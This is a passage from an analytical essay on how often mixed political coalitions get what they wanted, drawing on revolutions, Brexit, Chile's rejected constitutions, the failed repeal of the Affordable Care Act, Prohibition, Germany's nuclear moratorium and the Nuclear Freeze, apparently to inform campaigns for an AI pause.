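| Pinckney | Transitions from non-democratic regimes, 1945–2015 | Transitions that began in other ways | When the democracy score settles, after 1–10 years | 74% democratic, against 29% |
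| Bayer, Bethke and Lambach | New democracies | Democracies that began without nonviolent resistance | Until breakdown | About 47 years, against 9 (no resistance) and 5 (violent resistance) |
| Dahl and colleagues | Non-democracies in each year, 1900–2019 | Years without mass mobilisation | Year by year | More transitions to democracy only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s |
| Wahman | 251 authoritarian elections, 1973–2004 | Elections with a divided opposition | Soon after the election and later | More wins, but only a short-lived gain in democracy |
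| Gamson | 53 American groups, 1800–1945 | One another | End of the campaign and its aftermath | 38% full response, 9% co-optation, 11% preemption, 42% collapse |

### Why there is no single rate

Most of these researchers did not know what the participants wanted. Beissinger's book uses surveys from only four revolutions, two in Ukraine and one each in Tunisia and Egypt. He describes these surveys as the most detailed records ever of the people who take part in revolutions. For the other 341 episodes, researchers have to infer aims from slogans, leaders' speeches and, at best, lists of people the police arrested or killed.

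Democracy scores are available for almost every country and year, but they are a poor measure of whether participants got what they wanted. By that measure, a transition to democracy is a success even if most of the crowd came out over jobs. If a new government instead raised wages and restricted the press, its score would fall, even though some of its supporters would have got exactly what they came for.

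The choice of date can also reverse the answer. A dataset that ends in 2015 cannot include the suspension of Tunisia's parliament in 2021. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* measures democracy both five and ten years after 36 successful revolts, which at least shows whether the result lasted. But a later date is not always better, because by then more wars, recessions and elections have happened that could have caused the change.

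Researchers also use different thresholds for success. Dahl and colleagues count a country as democratic once its polyarchy score passes 0.4, while Pinckney suggests that most observers would want roughly 0.6. A country that settles at 0.5 would count as a success only by the first standard.

Famous cases are also misleading. Beissinger told Laczó that research on revolutions has relied heavily on a few classic examples, which makes it hard to generalise. Iran and Egypt come up in almost every discussion of captured revolutions because their outcomes were so dramatic. Uprisings that led to a dull but decent government attract less attention, so a reader who knows only the famous ones will probably overestimate how often things go badly wrong. Large datasets correct for this, but they provide much less information about each case.

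### How mixed aims guarantee disappointment

When factions of a coalition want incompatible policies, some members are certain not to get their first choice. If there are three equal factions and the government adopts one faction's policy, two-thirds of the members will be disappointed. If it adopts none of the three policies, all of them will be. With *k* equal factions, the share disappointed is at least 1 − 1/*k*, which is half for two factions and 80% for five. If the factions are unequal, the minimum is the share of members outside the largest one.

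This minimum applies to one issue at a time, and only if the policies are incompatible. The three Orange camps in Ukraine were about equal in size, but two opposed privatising large firms. A government that kept those firms state-owned would have disappointed only about a third of the crowd on that issue.

However, members are more likely to be disappointed on at least one issue when several are decided. Suppose a new government settles five questions, siding with two-thirds of the coalition each time, and members' views on one question are unrelated to their views on the others. Only about 13% of members, or (2/3)⁵, will get their way on all five. The other 87% will see at least one outcome they didn't want, even though the majority won every time. Anyone measuring how often outcomes differ from what members wanted can therefore get a very large or fairly small figure by choosing how many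 issues to count.

### Disappointment, average and spread

Participants who miss their first choice may still be better off than before, so we can't infer the average outcome or how widely outcomes vary from the share who miss it. In the examples below, a participant has a one-in-three chance of getting her first choice and scores the old status quo as 0.

| What she gets if another faction prevails | Score of her first choice | Score otherwise | Chance of disappointment | Average | Standard deviation |
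|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller improvement | 6 | 3 | 67% | 4 | 1.4 |
| No improvement | 12 | 0 | 67% | 4 | 5.7 |
| Something worse than before | 6 | −3 | 67% | 0 | 4.2 |

The chance of disappointment is the same in all three examples, so she cannot use it to decide whether to join. In the first example, she gains under every outcome. In the second, she gains just as much on average but usually gets nothing. In the third, she should expect no gain and faces a large risk of harm.

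Studies of aftermaths mostly measure average outcomes, but Pinckney's figures also allow a crude comparison of spread. If transitions that ended in democracy score 1 and all others score 0, the standard deviation is 0.44 for nonviolent transitions and 0.46 for the rest. On this measure, nonviolent campaigns had much better results on average than other ways of ending a dictatorship, and their results varied about as much. Leaving the regime in place would probably have been more predictable, since most dictatorships change little from year to year. This scoring treats a mildly corrupt autocracy and a civil war as the same failure, so it misses the extreme outcomes that matter most to a cautious person.

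### What a careful forecaster could say

A forecaster could defend a 25% to 50% chance that, within about ten years, a winning coalition's result falls clearly short of the main aim its members share. The lower end comes from the 26% of Pinckney's nonviolent transitions that did not reach even minimal democracy. Allowing for later breakdowns raises the figure to about 40%, and the weaker record of mobilisation since the mid-2010s is a reason to go somewhat higher. Gamson's 35% figure for partial successes falls in the same range, but he measured something different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

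The chance that a member doesn't get their full programme is more like 50% to 90%. That range depends mainly on arithmetic, and a member can estimate the chance for a particular coalition by counting its factions and the issues that divide them. Both ranges apply only after a coalition wins. They are judgements based on imperfect substitutes for what people wanted, and new evidence could easily move them by ten or twenty percentage points.

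The same arithmetic applies to policy campaigns because it does not depend on a coalition's goal. Wahman's explanation should apply too. A party that demands strict public control of AI while in opposition may prefer, once in government, to use the most capable systems itself.

The percentages for democracy don't transfer well to AI policy. Nonviolent campaigns seem to help democracy partly because they teach people to organise and settle disputes peacefully, and nothing obviously equivalent would make an AI rule turn out well. The countries in Pinckney's data also started with an average democracy score of 0.23, so most had little democracy to lose. Those that failed to improve usually got another undemocratic government much like the last. Existing AI policy may have much more room to get worse, so these data are a poor guide to the worst case for a policy campaign.

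Gamson's groups worked in a political system much more like the one AI campaigners face, but his latest cases date from 1945. Policy campaigns are easier to measure in one respect, because their demands and the resulting law are usually both in writing. Anyone can compare the two texts, check whether the law is still in force ten years later, and see what people did once it applied.

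## What followed votes that rejected the status quo without choosing a replacement?

Votes on policy are a closer comparison for an AI pause than revolutions, because they leave the government in place. In Britain, Chile and the United States, voters or legislators committed to ending an arrangement before they had agreed on a replacement, while New Zealand's voters chose the replacement first.

### Britain leaves the European Union

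On 23 June 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union (EU). Ashcroft (2016), in *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday… and why*, surveyed 12,369 people after they had voted. Of those who voted Leave, 49% said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. Another 33% wanted to regain control over immigration and borders, 13% objected to having no say over the EU's future growth, and 6% expected economic gains. About four in ten Leave voters were Conservatives and two in ten were Labour supporters. LSE's *Leavers have a better understanding of Remainers' motivations than vice versa* (2018) describes another poll in which self-government also came first. In that poll, 45% chose a better balance between acting independently and cooperating with other countries, and 26% chose immigration. Both polls made people choose from a short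 list.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* calls Leave voters a very mixed crowd, but they had more in common than the Maidan protesters did. Self-government and control of immigration are compatible aims, and EU membership limited both. The harder disagreements were about what to give up to achieve them.

The Brexit ballot offered only "remain" and "leave". Leaving could have meant staying in the EU's single market and accepting free movement of people, or having no trade deal at all. In PSA Parliaments' *The Parliamentary Battle over Brexit* (2023), Meg Russell and Lisa James write that the Leave campaign published no detailed prospectus and that the government forbade civil servants to prepare for a Leave win. The vagueness was partly deliberate. Dominic Cummings, who ran the main Leave campaign, argued in 2015 that a detailed exit plan would divide opponents of the EU and give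 the other side something to attack.

Theresa May, who had supported Remain, became prime minister and wrote the first version of the replacement. She adopted the hardliners' demand to leave the single market and the customs union, which sets common tariffs. Her negotiators had to avoid a hard border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, so her deal could have kept the whole UK close to EU rules. In January 2019, MPs rejected it by 432 votes to 202. Of the 118 Conservatives who voted against it, 90 had backed Leave. According to Russell and James, these hardliners considered the deal Brexit in name only but never had a detailed plan of their own.

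May lost twice more, by 149 votes and then by 58. Britain would leave without a deal if MPs approved nothing, and the agenda setter model suggests that such an unpopular fallback should have helped her. But her opponents disagreed about what would happen if they voted no. Some hardliners were content to leave without a deal, while many former Remainers hoped for a second referendum, so both groups could see a defeat for May as progress.

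Four days before her third defeat, on 29 March, MPs took control of the parliamentary timetable so that they could vote on the alternatives themselves. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019) lists eight options from the first round, and UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019) lists four from the second. None won a majority. These were the main ones:

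| Option | 27 March 2019 (for–against) | 1 April 2019 (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Single market and a customs arrangement | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Leave with no deal | 160–400 | Not on the list |

If two MPs had switched sides in the second round, the customs union would have passed, although the vote would not have bound the government. The voting method may also have mattered. MPs voted yes or no on every option, so they could vote against their second choice to help their first. The Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit* notes that other methods, such as eliminating the least popular option in each round, would have been more likely to identify a winner. The deadlock is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that no version of Brexit could have won a majority.

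Boris Johnson, a leader of the Leave campaign, replaced May in July 2019. His deal with the EU kept only Northern Ireland close to EU rules, an arrangement that May had rejected because it put a border in the Irish Sea. He won an 80-seat majority in December, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Parliament spent less than half a day on the trade agreement that followed, according to the Institute for Government's *Brexit at 10*. One faction of the Leave side thus gained control of the terms through a party leadership contest and then a general election.

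#### Did Leave voters get what they wanted?

Whether Leave voters got lower immigration depends heavily on the date. Net migration is the number of people who move to the UK for at least a year minus the number who leave. It was 321,000 in the year to June 2016, according to Migration Observatory's *Net migration roller coaster ride sees record fall from record peak*, and peaked at 944,000 in the year to March 2023. By the year to June 2026 it had fallen to 77,000, the lowest since 1997 outside the pandemic, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Long-term international migration, provisional*. A Leave voter who wanted lower immigration could have called Brexit a disaster in 2023, when net migration was almost three times its level at the referendum. Three years later it was about a quarter of the referendum level, and below the 100,000 target that the government had missed for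 years and dropped in 2019.

The latest figure is provisional. Part of the fall in total net migration comes from British citizens, because 137,000 more of them left than arrived. Net migration among everyone else was still about 213,000.

Brexit also explains only part of these changes. *Net migration to the UK* (Sumption, Brindle and Walsh, 2026) attributes the rise to people from outside the EU. The government let foreign students stay on to work, opened work visas to care workers and admitted people from Ukraine and Hong Kong. Universities and care homes also recruited more abroad because they were short of money or staff. Conservative and Labour governments tightened the rules from 2024, and arrivals fell. Britain could restrict most non-EU immigration even as an EU member. The clearest effect of leaving was on EU citizens, who lost free movement in January 2021. More of them have left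 than arrived since 2022, although their net migration began to fall straight after the referendum.

Many Leave supporters would reply that regaining legal control was itself the aim, and Britain achieved it. On this view, even the 2023 peak resulted from decisions made by British ministers, whom British voters could punish. The survey experiment *Where is the EU–UK relationship heading?* supports this reply, since Leave voters most often chose full control of regulation even if exports to the EU remained restricted. If the 49% in Ashcroft's poll meant what they said, the largest group of Leave voters got most of what they wanted.

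That control is incomplete, though. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, and much of the power that returned from Brussels went to ministers. The Institute for Government describes a government plan to let ministers follow EU rules in some sectors, with no British vote on them.

In April 2017, before Brexit negotiations began, Hobolt, Tilley and Leeper showed 3,293 people pairs of possible settlements that differed on eight points, including immigration, trade and payments to the EU (*Policy Preferences and Policy Legitimacy After Referendums*, 2020). People said which settlement they preferred and whether each would respect the referendum result. On average, they thought only about three in ten would, and the share was lower among Leave voters than Remain voters. Leave voters were also evenly split on whether EU citizens already in Britain should have to go. The survey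 combined the features at random, so it included some settlements no negotiator would have proposed, which probably lowered the ratings.

Most Leave voters have nevertheless stood by their decision. Smith (2025), in *Nine years after the EU referendum, where does public opinion stand*, reports that 68% of them still thought it right, and YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit 10 years since the referendum* reports that 23% thought it wrong. Six in ten Britons called Brexit a failure. Some Leave voters may see it as a good decision that politicians carried out badly.

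### Chile's two rejected constitutions

In October 2019, a rise in metro fares in Santiago set off mass protests about pensions, health care, schools and the cost of living. Within a month, most parties in Congress had agreed to ask voters whether to replace the constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Many on the left wanted a new constitution to guarantee social rights. Others objected mainly that Pinochet's regime had written the existing one, and some politicians on the governing right hoped a vote would restore order.

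On 25 October 2020, 78% of voters in Chile voted to draft a new constitution. On a second question, about who should write it, 79% preferred a fully elected convention to one in which members of Congress would hold half the seats. The vote settled how the drafters would be chosen but left the content of the constitution undecided.

The convention had 155 members and needed a two-thirds majority for each article. The right won only 37 seats, 15 short of the number needed to block an article, so left-wing parties and independents could write the text without it. Their 388-article draft defined Chile as a "plurinational" state of several peoples, replaced the Senate and guaranteed access to abortion. On 4 September 2022, 62% of voters rejected it.

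The two votes drew somewhat different voters, because voting was voluntary in 2020, when about half the electorate took part, and compulsory in 2022, when about 86% did. But higher turnout cannot explain the whole result. About 5.9 million people had voted for a new constitution and only 4.9 million voted for the draft, so at least a million people who had supported replacement did not support the draft.

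Party leaders then tried to limit what the next drafters could write. They agreed on 12 principles, had experts write a first draft, and gave an elected council of 51 members the power to change it. The Republican Party of José Antonio Kast, which had opposed replacing the constitution at all, won 23 seats. Together with 11 members from the traditional right, it had more than the three-fifths needed to approve changes. Opponents of the original demand now controlled the agenda, and they produced a conservative text that many feared would threaten Chile's limited abortion rights. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected that text too.

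The old constitution is still in force, although in 2022 Congress made it easier to amend. The 78% who voted to replace it got an outcome about as far as it could be from what they wanted. But the final votes also protected them, by preventing both the left and the right from imposing a constitution that most people disliked.

### The failed repeal of the Affordable Care Act

Republicans in Congress had promised since 2010 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's health insurance law. The law expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, subsidised private insurance and penalised most people who went without insurance. After the 2016 election, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. As members of one party, they had more in common than a typical negative coalition, but they disliked the law for different reasons. Some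 conservatives wanted the federal government out of health insurance. Other Republicans wanted lower premiums, and several senators from states that had expanded Medicaid wanted to protect the people it now covered.

The Republican slogan "repeal and replace" did not specify a replacement for the Affordable Care Act. The House passed a version in May 2017 by 217 votes to 213. In the Senate, where Republicans had 52 of the 100 seats, Majority Leader Mitch McConnell drafted bills with a small group of colleagues and put three proposals to a vote in four days.

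| Proposal | Date in July 2017 | Vote (for–against) | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal with a full replacement | 25 | 43–57 | 9 |
| Repeal, with two years to find a replacement | 26 | 45–55 | 7 |
| Repeal of a few provisions, including the penalties | 28 | 49–51 | 3 |

Different Republicans defeated each version. Rand Paul and Mike Lee opposed the first because it kept too much of the existing law, then voted for the second. Senators who worried about Medicaid did the reverse. Six of the seven Republicans who rejected the second proposal had voted for a very similar bill in 2015, when they knew Obama would veto it.

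The third proposal was so narrow that some senators supported it only after House leaders indicated they would negotiate further before passing anything. John McCain, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski voted against it, and the law survived.

Opponents of the Affordable Care Act later got parts of what they wanted. In December 2017, Congress reduced the penalty for being uninsured to zero. The budget law of July 2025, from which senators had removed the moratorium on state AI laws, made deep cuts to Medicaid. Republicans could pass each of these changes without agreeing on a new health system.

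### New Zealand chooses the replacement first

New Zealand used to elect one member of parliament per district, and whoever got the most votes won. In 1978 and 1981, Labour won more votes than National but fewer seats, so National governed. Social Credit, a smaller party, received 21% of the vote in 1981 but only two of the 92 seats. Governments of both main parties then pushed through free-market reforms that many of their own voters had not expected. Supporters of electoral reform therefore included people who wanted fairer representation for small parties and people who simply wanted to punish politicians.

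An independent commission had already designed a replacement. In 1986 it recommended a mixed-member proportional system, in which people vote for both a local representative and a party, and each party's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the party vote.

The ballot of September 1992 had two questions. On the first, 85% voted to change the system. The second offered four alternatives, and 71% chose the one the commission had recommended. Parliament then passed a law that set out the new system in detail, including the number of seats, but would take effect only if voters approved it. They did so in November 1993, by 54% to 46%. Many leading politicians in both main parties disliked the new system, but the law was already complete, so they had little chance to rewrite it after losing.

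New Zealand held its first election under the new rules in 1996. Seats now matched votes much more closely, and no party won a majority alone until 2020. People who wanted proportional representation got it, but some other hopes went unmet. After the 1996 election, New Zealand First formed a coalition with National, though many New Zealand First supporters had expected the party to remove National from power. The reform also enlarged parliament from 99 seats to 120. In a non-binding referendum in 1999, more than 80% voted to go back to 99, but parliament did not act. Even so, about 58% voted to keep the new system in 2011.

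### What naming the replacement seems to change

| Case | What happened if nobody agreed | Who had the final say on the replacement | Main shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Exit without a deal, unless the EU allowed a delay | Parliament, after a new election | Met |
| Chile | The old constitution stayed | Voters | Not met |
| United States | The existing law stayed | The Senate | Mostly not met |
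| New Zealand | The old voting system stayed | Voters | Met |

In New Zealand, supporters of change argued among themselves mainly before the decisive vote. The share who wanted change fell from 85% to 54% once voters faced a particular system and an organised campaign against it. But turnout was much higher in 1993, and the number of votes for change stayed almost the same, at about 1.03 million. New Zealand had no net loss like Chile's million votes, probably because its supporters of change already knew which system was likely to replace the old one.

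Chileans rejected both drafts even though they knew exactly what was in them, so a detailed text is not enough by itself. Unlike New Zealanders, they had no chance to choose between several designs first, and each drafting body had reason to think that its election victory was a mandate for its programme. Chile is an exception to the pattern in the revolutions, where the agenda setter won every yes-or-no referendum. The 78% vote in 2020 may have led the drafters to overestimate how much Chileans would accept to be rid of the old constitution.

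A coalition can also lose by naming the replacement. In 1999, Australians voted on becoming a republic with a president chosen by parliament. Polls had shown wide support for a republic, but the proposal lost by 55% to 45% after some republicans voted no because they wanted to elect the president directly. The Brexit vote was close enough that Britain would have stayed in the EU if one Leave voter in 25 had disliked a specific exit plan enough to choose Remain. Cummings therefore had good tactical reasons to avoid a plan, although the lack of one later hurt the Leave voters who opposed May's deal.

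The default outcome if nobody agreed on a replacement also mattered. In Chile and the United States, the existing law stayed in place, but in Britain the approaching exit date put pressure on everyone to accept something. The default under an AI pause would depend on whether the law set an end date. If it did, companies could resume training on that date if the coalition hadn't agreed on what came next. If it didn't, the pause would continue unless the people who wanted development to continue built a new majority.

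Four well-known cases cannot show that naming a replacement causes better results. New Zealand is the only clear success, and it also had a respected commission, several years of discussion and a reform that its parliament could carry out alone. Britain's terms depended on the EU, so even a detailed Leave plan could have failed in negotiations. A plan for an AI pause could likewise fail if China refused its terms. Coalitions may also name a replacement mainly when their members already agree, in which case the agreement would explain the better results. Separating these explanations would take a large sample of votes, including the many in which a coalition named its replacement and lost.

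## What followed when mixed coalitions won bans and moratoria?

Members of a coalition can demand a halt without agreeing on what comes afterwards, but someone still has to decide what the halt covers and when it ends. Those decisions largely determined which members were satisfied when Americans banned alcohol, Germany suspended nuclear power, peace groups tried to freeze the nuclear arms race, and more than 1,000 organisations campaigned against landmines.

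### Prohibition in the United States

The Anti-Saloon League, a church-based pressure group founded in 1893, led what The Christian Century calls an "odd coalition of southern Democrats, suffragists, progressives and industrialists". Many women's groups wanted to protect families from drunken husbands, while industrialists wanted sober workers. Progressives often saw saloons as the headquarters of corrupt city politicians. A New York Journal of Books review of *Last Call*, Daniel Okrent's history of Prohibition, adds the Industrial Workers of the World (a radical union), anti-immigrant campaigners and the Ku Klux Klan. The Klan was still tiny when Congress passed the Prohibition amendment in 1917, so it mattered more in the 1920s, when it supported enforcement.

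All these groups disliked the saloon. The historian Lisa McGirr told the Carnegie Council (2019) that the campaign succeeded "by building a coalition around this anti-saloon sentiment" and particularly targeted immigrants' drinking. But people who wanted to close saloons did not necessarily want to ban alcohol everywhere. The Fortnightly Review (2010) recounts that the Progressive party endorsed votes for women in 1912 but did not endorse national prohibition in 1916. Thirteen of its state conventions, all in rural or semi-rural states, had backed statewide prohibition in 1914.

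The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in January 1919, banned the "manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" for drinking, starting a year later. It did not define "intoxicating". According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate Overrides the President's Veto of the Volstead Act*, some members of Congress who had voted for the amendment assumed the ban would cover spirits but exempt beer and wine. Brewers and winemakers also wrongly thought they might escape the ban and even profit from the end of hard liquor, according to *National Prohibition Act (1919)*.

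The head of the Anti-Saloon League drafted the Volstead Act of October 1919, which set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, far below the strength of ordinary beer. Canada's prohibition laws set it at 2.5%. Congress passed the Act over President Woodrow Wilson's veto, by 65 votes to 20 in the Senate. Supporters of legal beer could have demanded an exemption in 1917, when the League needed two-thirds of each chamber to pass the Prohibition amendment. By 1919 the ban was already in the Constitution, and they could only argue about how to apply it.

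The League had less control over enforcement. The presidents and Congresses of the 1920s favoured small government, and Congress was reluctant to pay for enough agents to enforce such a strict rule. Bootleggers supplied speakeasies (illegal bars) and bribed officials to leave them alone.

Members who wanted less drunkenness were partly successful. In the early years of Prohibition, problem drinking, deaths from liver cirrhosis and arrests for public drunkenness all fell, according to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. But hundreds of people died from bad bootleg alcohol and organised crime grew, according to Baker's *Last Call*, a review of Okrent's book. Progressives who had hoped to clean up city politics got more corruption. Supporters who had expected beer and wine to stay legal were disappointed as soon as Congress passed the Volstead Act, which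 banned both. The Anti-Saloon League's leaders got almost exactly the law they wanted, but it lasted less than 14 years.

### The coalition that ended Prohibition

The campaign for repeal was just as mixed. Al Smith, a liberal Democrat, worked alongside Pierre du Pont, a conservative industrialist who helped lead the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. Many of the association's wealthy members feared that federal control of alcohol would lead to federal control of business. In October 1931, some 18,000 labourers, veterans and members of fraternal organisations marched through Newark with signs that read "We want beer" (Thornton, 2020, *Women campaigned for Prohibition—then many changed their minds*).

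The largest group was the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which claimed 1.5 million members by the end of 1933. According to *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979), its founder, Pauline Sabin, had supported the Eighteenth Amendment because she thought it would help her two sons. She turned against it, also out of concern for children, when she saw teenagers drinking in speakeasies, whose owners had no licence to lose.

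Opponents of Prohibition disagreed about how far to go. In a 1930 poll by the magazine Literary Digest, 40.4% of the 4.8 million respondents wanted repeal, 29.1% wanted to allow only beer and wine, and 30.5% wanted to keep the ban. Almost 70% wanted change, but no option had a majority. If the ban's supporters preferred legal beer and wine to full repeal, as seems likely, the compromise would have beaten repeal by about 60% to 40%. It would also have beaten the ban by about 70% to 30%. These figures are only a rough guide to public opinion, because the magazine's polls could be badly biased, as its wrong forecast of the 1936 election showed.

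The compromise briefly became law in March 1933, when Congress amended the Volstead Act to legalise weak beer and wine, as vLex's *Volstead Act 41 Stat. 305 (1919)* notes. Because the Eighteenth Amendment didn't define "intoxicating", the League had been able to ban beer by ordinary law, and its opponents could legalise it the same way. But Sabin's organisation had rejected this solution because it would leave the federal government in charge and do little to stop bootlegging. The Depression also made the jobs and taxes from a legal alcohol industry more attractive. On 5 December 1933, the states finished ratifying the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth and let each state control alcohol brought across its borders.

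The repeal groups refused to design a national system to replace Prohibition, although critics asked them to. Jouett Shouse, president of du Pont's association, said it was "none of my business" which liquor laws other states adopted. By 1936, 25 states licensed private sellers, 15 sold spirits in government stores, and eight still banned liquor sales. Kyvig reports that from 1936 to 1941, Americans drank about 60% as much alcohol per person as in 1915. The Depression may explain part of that drop, but most states also restricted bars so tightly that the old saloon never came back. Temperance supporters therefore kept some of what they valued after losing the ban.

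The members of the repeal coalition did not have to accept the same rule, because each state could choose its own. The main disappointment was for the many leaders who had also wanted to limit federal power in general. On the night of the victory dinner, Shouse was already attacking President Roosevelt's plan for a federal alcohol agency. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind that agency in 1935, and the federal government mostly limited itself to taxing alcohol. But Roosevelt was greatly expanding federal power in other areas, and some repeal leaders had by then founded a new organisation to fight his policies.

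### Germany's three-month moratorium

The German movement against nuclear power began in the 1970s. Farmers and winegrowers objected to reactors near their land, environmentalists worried about radioactive waste, and peace activists associated reactors with nuclear weapons. The Green party grew partly out of these protests. In 2002, the Greens and their Social Democratic partners in government passed a law that would have closed all the country's reactors by the early 2020s. In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

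A few months later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. Germany's seven oldest reactors went offline, and an eighth, already out of service, stayed shut. The government had not set conditions for restarting them. It asked two commissions for advice. One, a group of engineers, found that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. The other, an ethics commission whose members included academics, politicians and clergy, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade.

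Merkel's government followed the ethics commission's advice. On 30 June 2011, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the eight idle reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because the government briefly delayed their closure during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Germany's temporary halt became permanent, but Germans had debated a nuclear phase-out for decades and had already passed a law for one. The Fukushima meltdowns gave Merkel a reason to return to roughly the timetable her government had just abandoned. Her party also faced an election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident, and the Greens won control of the state government despite the halt. The power companies sued, and in 2021 the federal government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

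Germany's anti-nuclear movement achieved its shared aim, though many members had wanted the reactors closed at once. The result was less satisfactory for those who opposed nuclear power out of concern for the environment, because other power plants had to replace the lost electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) made the best-known estimate of the damage in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and net imports made up most of the difference, and put the phase-out's cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution.

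An earlier version by Jarvis and colleagues, in 2019, put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which accounted for over 70% of the cost. That implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. Halving this value would cut the total to less than $8 billion without changing the number of deaths.

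The estimates depend on what Germany would have done otherwise. Supporters of the phase-out argue that closing reactors made room for wind and solar power, and that comparisons holding everything else constant miss this effect. Coal generation fell substantially during the 2010s as renewable power grew. However, Germany had been subsidising renewables heavily since 2000, and it could probably have closed coal plants faster with its reactors still running. Parliament did not pass a law to end coal power until 2020, nine years after the nuclear vote.

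Another objection is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophic accident precisely. Jarvis and colleagues reply that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that the phase-out was worth it. Their reply addresses the concerns of people who want to minimise expected harm, but not of those who think it is wrong to leave radioactive waste to later generations whatever the benefits. The evidence that the closures increased pollution deaths is much stronger than any particular estimate of their cost.

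### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had already been campaigning for the United States to halt alone. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how Forsberg persuaded them that most Americans would support a mutual halt. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of a mutual halt.

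The nuclear freeze campaign included both radical pacifists and arms control experts who had lost their influence in government, according to Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026). In California, it brought together Catholic bishops, feminists, corporate lawyers and both of President Ronald Reagan's daughters, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Many pacifists saw a freeze as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. Some arms control experts doubted that governments could negotiate a freeze but endorsed the idea to push Reagan into resuming talks, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*.

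Forsberg's plan was fairly detailed, but the coalition never agreed on an authoritative version. One difficulty was that some aircraft could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Supporters suggested allowing new aircraft only if they could not carry nuclear weapons, replacing old aircraft one for one, or exempting aircraft and freezing only the warheads. Critics replied that negotiators would need years to settle such questions, while the arms race continued.

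The campaigners planned several years of local organising before they asked Congress for anything, but sympathetic politicians moved first. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution asking the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, although Forsberg had called for an immediate one. Cortright (2022) writes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the campaign had little choice but to go along. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, sees this as typical of American politics, which gives protest movements easy access to institutions that then divide and absorb them.

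The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. On 4 May 1983 it passed a non-binding one by 278 to 149, after opponents had added many amendments. Under one amendment, nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. Another would have ended a freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time.

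Both sides claimed victory. Reagan called the freeze resolution "greatly improved" but "internally inconsistent", and still refused to support it (Reagan Library (1983)). Soon afterwards, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. In October, the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40.

At the end of 1983, the freeze campaign asked Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests and new missiles as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile, as some had done, so the campaign lost supporters in Congress. Part of its earlier majority had backed the freeze only because the resolution had no practical effect.

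#### Did the campaign change arms control?

Reagan was re-elected in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze. They later agreed to larger cuts than most campaigners had expected. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. A 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons as well.

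Wittner gives the campaign much of the credit. His best evidence is a remark Reagan made to his secretary of state in autumn 1983, during large protests. "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", Reagan said, perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner also points out that Gorbachev met leaders of Western peace groups and said his thinking had drawn on their ideas.

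In *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) reviews a book that credits the activists and finds that it exaggerates their influence. Reagan wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, not freeze them. He also put hundreds of new American missiles in Western Europe, which gave him something to trade for the Soviet ones. A freeze adopted in 1982 would have prevented that trade. But Reagan first offered to eliminate these missiles in 1981, when protests in Europe were already large, and many observers thought he expected the Soviets to refuse. Public pressure could therefore have affected his offer even though he rejected the campaigners' plan.

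Documents from Reagan's White House show that officials took the campaign seriously, but most of those Maar quotes are about public relations. One aide advised using "freeze language" to win over part of the movement. It is easier to show that the campaign changed what Reagan said than that it changed the terms he offered. The treaties also required a Soviet leader willing to sign them, and Gorbachev took office only in 1985.

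Campaigners who had used the nuclear freeze to restart negotiations eventually got most of what they wanted, but pacifists who hoped for abolition did not. The movement's clearest win in Congress was on nuclear tests, which are much easier to define and detect than an arms race. Congress halted American tests for nine months in 1992. President Bill Clinton extended the halt the next year and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996.

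### The landmine treaty

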